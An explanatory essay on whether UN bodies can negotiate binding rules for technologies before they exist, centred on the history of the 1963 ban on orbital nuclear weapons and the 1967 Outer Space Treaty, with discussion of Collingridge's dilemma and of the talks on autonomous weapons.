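# Can United Nations bodies negotiate binding rules for a technology before it fully exists?

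## United Nations rule-making and technologies that do not yet exist

United Nations bodies have sometimes written binding rules for an activity before any state practised it regularly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon more than two years before anyone walked there. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Talks on these weapons began in Geneva after a 2013 decision, but in November 2026 they had still not reached treaty negotiations.

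An early rule is one that states agree on before the activity it governs is in regular use. Early rules are difficult to make partly because they must go through the same procedure as any other international rule, and partly because of timing, which affects what anyone can know about the technology and who already expects to profit from it.

### From a draft to a binding rule

States take on most of their international legal duties by consent, because international law has no parliament to impose them. They usually consent through a treaty or a protocol, which is a further agreement attached to a treaty. Both are binding instruments, which means they create legal duties for the states that join them, but not for others.

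Rule-making starts in a committee or at a conference, where government delegates bargain over a text. Outer space has a standing committee, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), whose Legal Subcommittee drafted the space treaties. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons.

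Once the delegates settle the wording, they adopt it. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish a treaty's form and content. Adoption does not bind any state. States then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, a signature authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The signatory has not yet consented to the treaty's duties, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

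A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it. Its government formally declares, often after a vote in parliament, that it accepts the treaty as law. Some states call this step "acceptance" or "approval", and a state that did not take part in the negotiations can join later by "accession". WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that all three have the same legal effect as ratification.

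A negotiated treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. To enter into force, it must meet a condition in its own text, usually a minimum number of ratifications. Negotiators can set that condition very high. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 44 states that must all ratify it, and it has not entered into force because some of them never did.

Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, surveyed research on how states agree on lasting rules for a particular area of their dealings. They noted that states often take two decades or more to settle the terms, and gave Antarctica and the northern fur seal as examples. By that measure the Geneva talks, thirteen years after the 2013 decision, are not unusually slow, and the space treaty, which came ten years after the first satellite, looks quick.

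A General Assembly resolution on a technology recommends conduct but does not by itself bind states. Every UN member has one vote, and a majority can pass a resolution without the approval of any national parliament. The Assembly can use resolutions to declare principles that states later write into a treaty, to endorse a treaty text drafted by a committee and invite governments to sign it, or to call a conference to negotiate one. News reports that "the UN has adopted" a treaty often describe a vote of this kind, after which any state, including one that voted yes, can still decline to join the treaty.

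### Consensus and voting

The space committee and the conventional weapons convention both decide by consensus. The chair presents a proposal, and it passes without a vote if no state formally objects. This is less strict than unanimity, because a delegation that dislikes a text can stay silent and one that could not afford to attend cannot object. It is still much harder to reach than a majority, because a single state can block a proposal, or threaten to block it and demand concessions in return for not objecting.

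Voting takes that power away. A majority can then adopt a text over the protests of the leading states, the few able to build or use the technology, but it cannot make them ratify it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No state that possesses such weapons took part in the negotiations, and none has joined since. The treaty therefore places no legal duty on any state that has them, though its supporters would say it still stigmatises the weapons, and perhaps it does.

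The choice of procedure is partly a choice between the risk that consensus may produce no text, or a very thin one, and the risk that voting may produce a strong text that the most important states ignore. But the decision rule cannot fully explain the contrast between outer space and autonomous weapons, since both were negotiated by consensus. In the space committee, the two states most able to block a treaty chose not to.

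### What "does not yet exist" can mean

People describe a technology as not yet existing in at least three situations. It may be possible but not deployed. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear bombs and rockets that could reach orbit, but neither had stationed a bomb there. It may exist in early forms. When the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began, some warships already carried guns that could track and fire at incoming missiles on their own. Or nobody may know whether it is possible. In the 1970s diplomats discussed banning weapons of mass destruction that would be based on scientific principles not yet discovered.

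These situations pose different problems for a drafter. A bomb in orbit is easy to describe, and a state that renounces it gives up nothing it has in service. When early forms of a technology exist, some navy already owns the equipment and some company sells it, so every proposed definition raises the question of whether it covers that equipment. If a weapon is undiscovered, drafters have no object to define and inspectors have nothing to look for. Advanced AI, meaning AI at or beyond the most capable systems of 2026, does not fit neatly into any one of these situations. A treaty on it would have to deal with both systems that people use every day and superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, which nobody has built.

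### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard statement of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

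*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, recasts the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects only become clear once people have built it at scale and arranged businesses and habits around it. By then, those businesses and habits have also created groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is, and these groups oppose acting on what has been learned.

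The article points out that history refutes the literal version of this claim, that nobody can ever govern a technology well. Industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and made civil aviation very safe. Control has been easiest where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A new engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. Control has been hardest for capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. The distinction also applies well to arms control, because people knew what a nuclear explosion does without any experience of bombs in orbit.

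National regulators achieved most of the successes, though, and they can overrule the industry concerned and tighten a limit again a few years later, while a UN committee that works by consensus can do neither. If anything, the dilemma should be worse for treaties than for the cases Collingridge had in mind, mainly nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the car.

Collingridge's remedy is quoted less often than his dilemma. Genus and Stirling set out to correct this neglect in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Collingridge wanted societies to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, keep several technical options open, and avoid commitments that they cannot make in small steps, rather than rely on better forecasts. He also warned that competition between states, as well as between firms, narrows the options because rivals end up perfecting the same design and stop looking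 at alternatives.

This advice does not clearly favour early treaties. A ban agreed in time keeps options open by preventing a technology from becoming entrenched. But a treaty is hard to correct, since changing its terms needs the consent of states that may by then prefer the flawed terms. The conventional weapons convention partly avoids this problem through separate protocols, which let states add rules for one kind of weapon at a time without reopening the rest.

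### When nobody knows who will gain

Collingridge treated early ignorance about a technology as an obstacle, but an older line of thought holds that a particular kind of ignorance makes agreement possible.

*The Reason of Rules* (1985), a book about constitutions by the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, distinguishes choosing a rule from choosing an outcome under an existing rule. Their example is a dairy farmer who will fight a cut in milk price supports because he can see exactly what it costs him. He might still accept a general rule against political interference in any price, because he cannot easily work out whether it would make him richer or poorer. The more general and lasting a rule is, the harder it is for people to tell how it will affect them, and the more reason they have to choose one they could accept in any position. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a 2023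 review of the book, accepts that this uncertainty makes agreement easier but leaves open whether the effect is large enough to make unanimous consent realistic.

The idea resembles the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, treats Rawls's version as a special case. He counts any rule as a veil rule if it restrains self-interest by leaving decision-makers unsure who will get the benefits and who will bear the burdens. This broader version could apply to diplomacy, because negotiators know which state they represent but may not know whether a rule will benefit it. In the 1960s, for example, the Soviet Union could not be sure whether it would reach the Moon first.

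In *The politics of international regime formation*, the political scientist Oran Young (1989) applied the argument to relations between states. He asked why states agree on rules for some problems but fail to agree on others that seem similar, and he drew on Rawls and on Brennan and Buchanan to explain the role of uncertainty. His evidence came from agreements on natural resources and the environment, which he presumed do not differ fundamentally from other international agreements. That is a large presumption for weapons, because one state's gain may be exactly what another fears.

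A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose two states are racing to a new territory. Whoever arrives first can make an exclusive claim worth 10, and the other then loses 12. If they agree beforehand on open access, each gets 0. A state whose chance of being first is *p* can expect the race to bring it

10*p* − 12(1 − *p*) = 22*p* − 12.

At a 50% chance this comes to minus 1, so the state prefers open access. At 70% it comes to plus 3.4, so the state prefers to race. The preference switches at about 55%, where 22*p* equals 12.

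That is a narrow margin. If both states agree on the odds, they both want open access only when the race is close to even. At 70 to 30, the favourite refuses, even though the other state expects to lose 5.4 and would much prefer a deal. The margin widens if the loss is larger. With a loss of 30 instead of 12, a state must be 75% sure of winning before it prefers the race. The states must also recognise the uncertainty. If each privately puts its own chance of winning at 60%, each expects to gain 1.2 and rejects open access, and together they lose 2.

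The example omits many factors, some of which would make agreement easier. The weaker state could pay the 70% favourite not to race, and any payment between 3.4 and 5.4 would leave both better off than racing. A government that dreads the worst outcome would also hold back even if its chance of winning were well above 55%. Some technologies threaten the winner too, and the figures don't include this risk.

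Other omissions make agreement look easier than it is. The calculation assumes that both states keep their word. This is reasonable for a territorial claim, since a secret claim is worth little, but a state can renounce a weapon and go on building it, so an agreement on weapons depends on verification, the means by which the parties check on one another. The example also treats each state as a single decision-maker. As Levy and colleagues stress, governments bargain at home as well as abroad, and a ministry or a manufacturer may stand to gain from a race that the country as a whole should avoid. Finally, the example includes only two states, while most UN members have no chance of being first in a race of this kind. They expect the full loss of 12 and will vote for open access every time, which is one reason a majority in the General Assembly is a poor guide to what the leading states will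 accept.

Most importantly, the odds change during negotiations. Two states that are equally likely to come out ahead when talks open may have chances of 70 and 30 percent five years later, and by then the state with the better chance has lost its reason to sign. Negotiations that last two decades can easily continue after the uncertainty that made them promising is gone.

A more basic objection is that the people who make rules often know what they will gain from them. In *Magna Carta Club*, the economist who writes the blog *Bet On It* argues that a few constitutional rules may fit Buchanan's account, but that most are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages", citing the US constitution as evidence. Something similar happens between states. Alongside negotiation, Levy and colleagues describe imposition, where one powerful state or a small group of them induces the others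 to accept the arrangement it prefers, and they add that real cases usually mix the two. An early treaty therefore does not prove that uncertainty led states to agree. The leading states may have agreed because none could tell who would win, or because the text restricted those who came later without requiring the leaders to give up anything they wanted.

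## The 1963 agreement not to put nuclear weapons in orbit

In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could have put them there, and neither had. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 adopted the Assembly's wording almost unchanged and made it binding. It took three years for the American and Soviet governments to both want the ban, largely because of a disagreement over how to verify compliance. They then settled a text in about four weeks.

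### Inspection and the spy satellites

President Eisenhower proposed a ban in 1960 and insisted on "appropriate verification" through the UN (Porteous, 2025, *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*). The United States usually took this position on arms control, and the Soviet Union usually rejected it.

By 1962 the United States had its own reason to dislike inspection. It was photographing the Soviet Union from orbit, through an office whose existence it kept secret until 1992, and foreign inspectors checking American launch pads for warheads might have discovered the satellites' cameras.

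In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), President Kennedy ordered a review of how to keep negotiating on disarmament and space without restricting or exposing US reconnaissance satellites. The memorandum does not mention bombs in orbit. Kennedy told the State Department to form a committee with the Defense Department, the CIA, NASA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and he wanted its report by 1 July.

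Porteous says this committee started in March 1962 and connects it with Soviet propaganda about Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in space. That cannot be right, because Kennedy's memorandum is dated 26 May and the test came six weeks later, in July.

In that test the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, describes street lamps failing in Hawaii, some 900 miles away, and a twenty-minute loss of communications between the United States and Australia. The worse damage came afterwards, when electrons from the blast, trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, wore out the solar cells of satellites that flew through them. Buono counts at least six damaged satellites, including a Soviet one and Britain's first, Ariel 1. Porteous puts the figure at eight of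 the 24 then in orbit.

The damaged satellites were an unusually vivid warning about nuclear explosions in space, which the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited in August 1963, but not about stationing bombs there. Nobody mentioned the satellites at the October 1963 meeting where American officials settled their position on orbital weapons.

The committee first advised that the United States oppose a separate ban. Porteous describes this advice as unanimous, while Buono reports disagreements within the committee. Canada had proposed such a ban in Geneva that spring without warning Washington, and the committee objected that the proposal did not provide for inspection. Its members also doubted that inspection would work. Existing instruments could miss a small warhead before launch, and the United States had no means of detecting one in orbit.

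The State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) gives the position the Council took on 10 July. The United States would support a ban on orbital weapons of mass destruction as part of a treaty on general and complete disarmament, with inspection of every missile and space launch. Outside specifically defined disarmament agreements, it would refuse pre-launch inspection of its satellites and any definition of peaceful uses that excluded "unlimited observation". Since nobody expected general and complete disarmament soon, this postponed the ban indefinitely.

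### Kennedy accepts a ban without inspectors

Kennedy asked whether the committee had considered a ban under which each side would verify the other's compliance on its own. Under this approach, which diplomats call reliance on national technical means, each state watches the other with its own satellites, radars and other intelligence instead of sending inspectors. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, replied that the option had not received a "full appraisal", and Kennedy ordered one. According to Buono, Kennedy also asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every area of disarmament, even where a simple declaration might serve its interests.

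The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected. They thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles launched from land or submarines. They argued that a ban without inspection would set a bad precedent and let the Soviet Union develop such a weapon secretly with no fear of being overtaken. The CIA worried that Soviet negotiators would try to attach a ban on spy satellites. Kennedy approved the separate ban anyway, according to Carl Kaysen's memo to the Secretary of State and others (1962), dated 2 October, but he asked to hear about any initiative before his diplomats took it to the UN.

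The Soviet Union rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit when an American official raised the idea on 17 October 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis had begun. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin answered that the United States would also have to remove its bases from Europe and Asia.

By the following summer Moscow's position had softened. The crisis had frightened both governments into taking arms control more seriously, and they had signed the test ban. The Soviet Union had also begun to get useful pictures from its own spy satellites, so it had less reason to condemn the American ones. Mexico offered a draft treaty on orbital weapons in June 1963, which kept the subject under discussion at the UN.

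In September the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff privately that his government had been "very wary" of American demands for inspection. Garthoff was well placed for such a talk. He spoke Russian and had drafted CIA estimates of Soviet attitudes to disarmament, as he recalled in ADST's oral history *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998). He told Usachev that the United States would not insist on inspection. On 19 September Gromyko announced at the General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space.

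Porteous gives Garthoff's initiative much of the credit, and the conversation probably explains the timing. But the assurance about inspection cannot have been the only thing that changed Gromyko's mind, since eleven months earlier he had refused because of foreign bases, a condition he now dropped.

### The meeting of 8 October 1963

Rusk then gathered the Committee of Principals, the senior officials responsible for arms control. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records their argument about wording.

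The Joint Chiefs preferred the term "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" because, as their representative General Hamlett explained, they had wanted to reserve the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit. Officials had anti-missile systems in mind. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out that this would remove the only check on compliance. Few objects were in orbit, so the sudden appearance of 100 to 500 more would be a reason to worry, but not if states could legitimately orbit large numbers of nuclear-armed defence satellites. He also doubted that any definition could distinguish twenty small warheads from one large one aimed at the same city.

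Paul Nitze, for the Defense Department, admitted that nobody had a clear idea why the interpretation needed to stay open. Rusk settled the matter by saying that people would ask whether the phrase covered all nuclear weapons, and that if the answer was anything but yes, "we had better not go into the arrangement at all". Hamlett agreed. The State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* also says that the United States would accept an explicit reference to nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union preferred one. The final text included both the phrase and the explicit reference.

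Officials of a single government therefore spent only part of a morning or afternoon on a problem of definition that might have occupied a conference for years. They all knew what a nuclear weapon was, and were arguing over an exception that one service wanted.

They had more trouble agreeing on the form of the agreement. Gromyko wanted it to be as close to a formal agreement as possible. Kennedy disliked anything resembling an executive agreement, which a president concludes without Senate approval, because he expected trouble with Congress. The Senate had approved the test ban only two weeks earlier, after three weeks of hearings and debate. A General Assembly resolution would avoid trouble with Congress and another round of Senate hearings.

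It also made the lack of inspection easier to accept. Nitze said a declaration of intentions hardly needed an exit clause. Rusk called the resolution the bottom of a "ladder of 'obligations'" and said they would see how far up they went. The officials decided that the American statement accompanying the resolution should leave room to reopen the question of verification and to withdraw if necessary.

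To keep control of the text, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to settle the wording between themselves, let other states put the resolution forward, and reject any amendment that either of them disliked. Mexico's ambassador submitted it to the General Assembly, which had more than a hundred members. The Assembly adopted it by acclamation on 17 October, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations.

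### From resolution 1884 to Article IV

UN General Assembly Resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), welcomed the intention of the United States and the Soviet Union not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. It called on all states not to place objects carrying such weapons in orbit around the Earth, install the weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in space "in any other manner".

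Article IV of the 1967 treaty repeats the three prohibitions almost word for word. The main difference is that the parties "undertake not to place" these objects in orbit, where the Assembly had only asked states "to refrain from placing" them there. The treaty thus turned a recommendation into a legal duty, which the United States accepted four years after Rusk's meeting.

Article IV still permits several military activities involving space. A ballistic missile may carry a nuclear warhead through space because it does not enter orbit. States may put conventional weapons in orbit and keep nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on the ground, as the United States did in the 1960s. They may also develop an orbital weapon and test it without a warhead. The article does not define "in orbit" or "weapons of mass destruction", and the treaty provides for visits to facilities on the Moon but not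 for inspections of satellites.

Neither government wanted such inspections. American negotiators were instructed to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to *Bombs in orbit*, a 2018 Space Review article on how the Johnson administration planned to check compliance. A resolution had let everyone avoid the question of how to verify compliance, but a binding promise raised it again. In September 1966 the Joint Chiefs warned that the United States could not verify whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction. Officials preparing for Congress in February 1967 conceded that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify.

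The administration answered that it did not need to find every bomb, because one nuclear weapon in orbit would not upset the strategic balance. An orbital force capable of doing so would need many weapons, as well as launches and ground support, and the United States was confident that it would notice those in time to respond. National technical means were good enough because they could reliably detect violations too small to matter.

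This argument holds for bombs meant for targets on Earth, but not for satellites. Starfish Prime had already shown that a single explosion can do much of the damage to them.

### What the two states gave up

American officials saw little military value in the weapon they were renouncing. In 1955 the National Security Council judged that attacking targets on Earth from a satellite would "always be a poor choice for the purpose". When Air Force generals asked for research on orbital bombardment in 1958, the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, forbade them to include it in their plans. The idea never got past design studies. In September 1962 another deputy secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future.

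Nuclear weapons in orbit had disadvantages compared with missiles in silos or submarines, which could already hit the same cities. Bringing a warhead down from orbit takes an extra rocket firing, which reduces payload and accuracy, and a satellite circling for months is exposed to attack.

Some informed people disagreed. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that orbital bombs might strengthen deterrence by making an attacker less certain of destroying everything in a surprise strike, and he attributed public horror at them partly to "intellectual laziness". The Joint Chiefs' belief that the technology would improve was also plausible. The Soviet Union spent substantial sums between 1961 and 1965 on three rockets for a system that would travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, and it paraded two of them through Red Square.

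Both governments also hedged against the other deploying such weapons. Kennedy gave top priority to an anti-satellite missile in August 1963, two months before the resolution. Under a policy paper from that year, published by the State Department, the United States would not deploy orbital weapons of mass destruction so long as the Soviet Union did not.

The ban therefore made the United States give up an option that most of its civilian leaders did not want, and it brought a benefit they were eager to have. Rusk told the October meeting that Soviet officials seemed to be tacitly accepting reconnaissance from space. The CIA's representative replied that this had been his agency's only problem. Buono calls the change in the Soviet attitude the biggest prize.

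The episode only weakly supports Brennan and Buchanan's argument that people agree on rules when they cannot foresee who will gain. American officials could judge fairly well what they would lose, and most thought it was very little. But they could not judge the Soviet programme, since the CIA rated its own ability to identify Soviet military space projects as "poor". Without a mutual promise, each side might have built a weapon it thought second-rate for fear that the other was building one.

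### Fractional orbits

The first test of compliance came within a month after the treaty entered into force. On 3 November 1967 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. The LBJ Library's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967) contains the transcript and the arguments that followed inside the US government.

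An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls in an arc. A FOBS rocket puts its warhead into a low orbit, about 100 miles up. Before the warhead completes an orbit, a second rocket slows it so that it drops onto the target. The low path could keep the warhead below the coverage of some American early-warning radars, and the flight could be up to ten minutes shorter. Defenders could not tell where the warhead would land until the braking rocket fired, roughly three minutes before impact.

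McNamara was not worried, because the weapon would carry a fraction of an ordinary missile's payload and would be too inaccurate to destroy American missiles in their silos. He thought Soviet planners wanted it for surprise attacks on bomber bases, but the United States was already deploying new radars that would restore the warning time.

When asked about the treaty, he replied, "They have agreed not to place warheads in full orbit." He reasoned that a fractional orbit did not violate it. The next day Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, protested that Article IV does not contain the phrase "full orbit." Welsh wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to complete a revolution, whether or not it does so.

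This is hard to fault as physics. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff defended McNamara's conclusion on better grounds. Nobody had evidence that the test vehicles carried nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not forbid testing a vehicle without them. Keeny also thought that the drafters had meant to stop states from keeping bombs in orbit in peacetime as a threat, and that a system for use only in war was closer to an ordinary missile. But he advised colleagues to play down the distinction between partial and full orbits, because the Soviet rocket could clearly complete several orbits.

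The State Department nevertheless made the distinction official. The United States was the party most likely to complain of a violation, but the department told every American embassy that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful if the warhead came down before completing an orbit. The Space Review attributes this lenient reading mainly to the administration's need for Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the administration considered far more important.

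According to Buono, the Soviet Union abandoned the system within twenty years without ever putting a warhead in orbit. On that evidence, it kept to the ban, although the American interpretation had made that easier. The precedent still held in March 2018, when President Vladimir Putin presented a new missile, Sarmat, with an animation that appeared to show it attacking along an orbital path. The State Department accused Russia of violating a different treaty and did not mention Article IV.

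### The alleged Russian anti-satellite weapon

In 2024 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said publicly that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Porteous describes this as an allegation that Russia was violating the treaty. Putin denied it.

Under the interpretation the United States adopted in 1967, Russia could develop such a weapon without breaching Article IV, but could not place a nuclear-armed one in orbit. In April 2024 the United States and Japan tried to narrow this gap with a draft Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban and also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, as any permanent member can do alone. Russian diplomats argued that the Council should address all weapons in space, including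 conventional ones, but their own draft failed in May.

The treaty has not changed since, and in 2026 it still gives other states no way to find out whether Sullivan or Putin was right. Porteous proposes that satellites fly close to a suspect object and look for nuclear material, and argues that the remaining obstacles are political rather than technical. That may be too optimistic, because Porteous gives no detection ranges and radiation weakens with the square of the distance. An inspecting satellite would have to come very near an object whose owner might not want it there.

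The 1960s argument that inspection was unnecessary is also much weaker now. Officials then could ignore a single hidden bomb because only a large orbital force would threaten cities and missile bases. An attack on satellites might need only one bomb. Porteous cites a US Defense Department agency's finding that one low-yield explosion at high altitude could disable every unprotected satellite in low orbit within weeks or months. Wiesner's warning sign, a few hundred new objects in the sky, is of little use now that more than 48,600 tracked objects circle the Earth.

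## The Outer Space Treaty of 1967

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit takes up one paragraph of a treaty with seventeen articles. Most of the other articles cover ordinary conduct in space, such as who may go there, who owns a spacecraft after it lands, and who pays for damage when one falls to Earth. States had already endorsed the main rules in General Assembly resolutions of 1961 and 1963. In 1966 the 28-member space committee took five months to turn them into a treaty, and spent most of that time on a handful of provisions that went further than the resolutions.

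### The committee and the Soviet boycott

The General Assembly set up a temporary space committee in December 1958, fourteen months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Only three of its 18 members were communist states. The Soviet government wanted as many seats for its allies as for those of the United States, and it boycotted the committee with Poland and Czechoslovakia. India and Egypt also stayed away, to avoid appearing to take sides. The 13 remaining members approved a report on legal questions that American officials had drafted.

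The United States had practical reasons for choosing the UN. Communist China had no seat there, and a UN committee made American plans look less partisan. Richard Gardner, a State Department official, told a British colleague that Washington mainly wanted to exploit space with other Western powers. It hoped to bring the work "under the UN umbrella" to shield it from Soviet and neutral criticism.

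Rules for space meant little without the Soviet Union, the only country besides the United States that could reach it. In December 1959 the Assembly created the permanent committee, with 24 members, seven of them socialist states. Kolosov (1997), a Russian professor of international law, writes in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that this membership suited Soviet interests. Even so, the committee did not meet until late November 1961. Chad, Morocco, Sierra Leone and Mongolia joined that December, and no other state joined for more than a decade.

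The same 28 states sat on the Legal Subcommittee. From 1962 both bodies worked by consensus, which the chair established by saying "unless I hear any objection".

### Whether to write rules so early

In the late 1950s, many government lawyers thought rules for space should wait. Chester Ward, the US Navy's judge advocate general, compared drafting them to writing a highway code without knowing how cars and trucks perform. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, expected quick codification to cause conflicts instead of preventing them. He also pointed out that waiting had already produced a useful result. No government had objected when satellites passed over its territory, so free passage was becoming an accepted rule without negotiation.

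Others drew the opposite lesson from the atomic bomb, which governments had failed to bring under international control in the 1940s. As Buono recounts in *The Province of All Mankind*, they feared that the two space powers would pass "a point of no return" after which an arms race could not be stopped. The boldest proposals came from outside government. In 1961 the New York lawyer William Hyman sent the UN a "Magna Carta of Space", which would have permanently banned war in space and made the planets the common property of all people, but diplomats never seriously considered it.

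The General Assembly took a middle course by adopting a few general principles, many of them about what states should not do, and leaving the details for later. This answered much of Ward's objection, because a ban on claiming the Moon does not depend on how well a lander works.

On 20 December 1961, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1721, based on an American proposal. Its two principles were that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in space, and that all states are free to explore and use space and celestial bodies but may not make them part of their territory. The resolution also asked states to tell the UN about their launches.

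The nine-point Declaration of Legal Principles followed on 13 December 1963. It repeated the rules of 1961 and added that a state is responsible for its national activities in space, pays for damage its spacecraft cause, keeps ownership of what it launches, and helps astronauts in distress. The Soviet Union had submitted the first draft in June 1962, and most of its provisions survived, as Kolosov points out. The three that did not would have banned war propaganda from space, outlawed reconnaissance satellites, and reserved all space activity for states. The compromise on the third allows companies to operate in space if a government authorises and supervises them.

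Both texts were only recommendations. In December 1965, Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Assembly that there would be a real need for a treaty on the Moon within a few years.

### The two drafts of 1966

Events moved faster than Goldberg expected. In February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon and sent back photographs. Luna 10 began orbiting the Moon in April, and the American Surveyor 1 landed there in early June. American astronauts were learning to dock spacecraft and work outside them. But no human had travelled beyond Earth orbit, no spacecraft had brought anything back from the Moon, and nobody had built anything there. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could reach the Moon, although France had launched its own small satellite in November 1965.

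State Department lawyers worried that astronauts would land before states had agreed to make no territorial claims. On 7 May President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty, and two days later Goldberg asked the committee's chairman, Kurt Waldheim of Austria, to call the Legal Subcommittee together early. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed something similar in a letter of 30 May. Dembling and Arons (1967), two NASA lawyers, write in their article-by-article history, *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, that both governments submitted full drafts on 16 June. Kolosov dates the Soviet draft a day before the American one and describes the two governments as racing in law as well as in space.

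The Soviet Union had wanted to wait for the General Assembly's autumn session but changed its mind on 17 June. The subcommittee met in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August and in New York from 12 to 16 September. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides already agreed on 80 percent of the text when they began. The table shows their main differences and how each ended.

| Subject | US position | Soviet position | Final treaty |
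|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of outer space | All of outer space |
| Territorial claims | Banned | Banned, in nearly the same words | Banned |
| Visits to stations on the Moon | Open "at all times" | Open on a basis of reciprocity, at an agreed time | Open on a basis of reciprocity, after reasonable notice |
| Reports on space activities | Compulsory | Voluntary | As far as "feasible and practicable" |
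| Tracking stations in other countries | For each host to negotiate | Equal conditions for all parties | Hosts must consider requests equally, but may refuse |
| Disputes | International Court of Justice | Consultation between the states | No procedure |
| Who may join | UN members and certain other states | All states | All states |

The United States quickly agreed that the treaty should cover outer space as well as celestial bodies. India, Japan, France and Mexico had joined the Soviet bloc in arguing that several articles would hardly work if they applied only on celestial bodies, and the wider scope did not interfere with any American plans. In return, the Soviet delegation agreed to consider American provisions on reporting and access that its own draft lacked.

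The American formula on membership would probably have excluded Communist China and East Germany. Goldberg accepted the Soviet alternative on the understanding that the United States did not recognise a government merely because it joined the treaty. Both delegations knew from earlier talks that they could not agree on how to handle disputes, so they dropped the subject to save time.

### Why the ban on territorial claims took minutes

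The article that forbids states to appropriate the Moon "provoked only a few minutes of debate", according to Dembling and Arons. The two drafts were almost identical, and the subcommittee needed to make only small changes to the wording. The working group that settled the text accepted this article on 2 August. In the week ending that day, it accepted nine articles, although a few words in one were still in dispute, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966).

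The treaty was agreed quickly partly because governments had already argued over the principles when only a resolution was at stake. The Assembly had endorsed the ban twice, and all nine points of the 1963 Declaration reappear in the treaty. The question of ownership had come up before the resolutions, when a Soviet probe carrying the national emblem struck the Moon in 1959. Lawyers discussed whether this gave the Soviet Union any legal title, but the Soviet government did not claim any.

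The closest model for the Outer Space Treaty was the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which twelve states had signed. The Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, guarantees freedom of research, and opens every station to inspection. Seven of the twelve states already claimed parts of Antarctica, so the drafters could only forbid new claims and leave the old ones unresolved. Nobody had claimed any part of the Moon, so the space treaty could rule out claims altogether. This is probably the clearest advantage its negotiators gained by acting early.

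Sceptics thought the ban was easy to agree on because governments gave up nothing by accepting it. The historian Walter McDougall, whom Buono quotes, mocked diplomats for celebrating as if "squads of astro- and cosmonauts" would otherwise have fought a colonial war on the Moon. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a use for lunar territory in 1966. But neither knew who would land first, and the State Department warned in a position paper that claims would restrict access and carry conflicts from Earth into space. The governments therefore faced the uncertainty that Brennan and Buchanan thought makes rules acceptable, but they also had little to give up, and the record does not show which mattered more.

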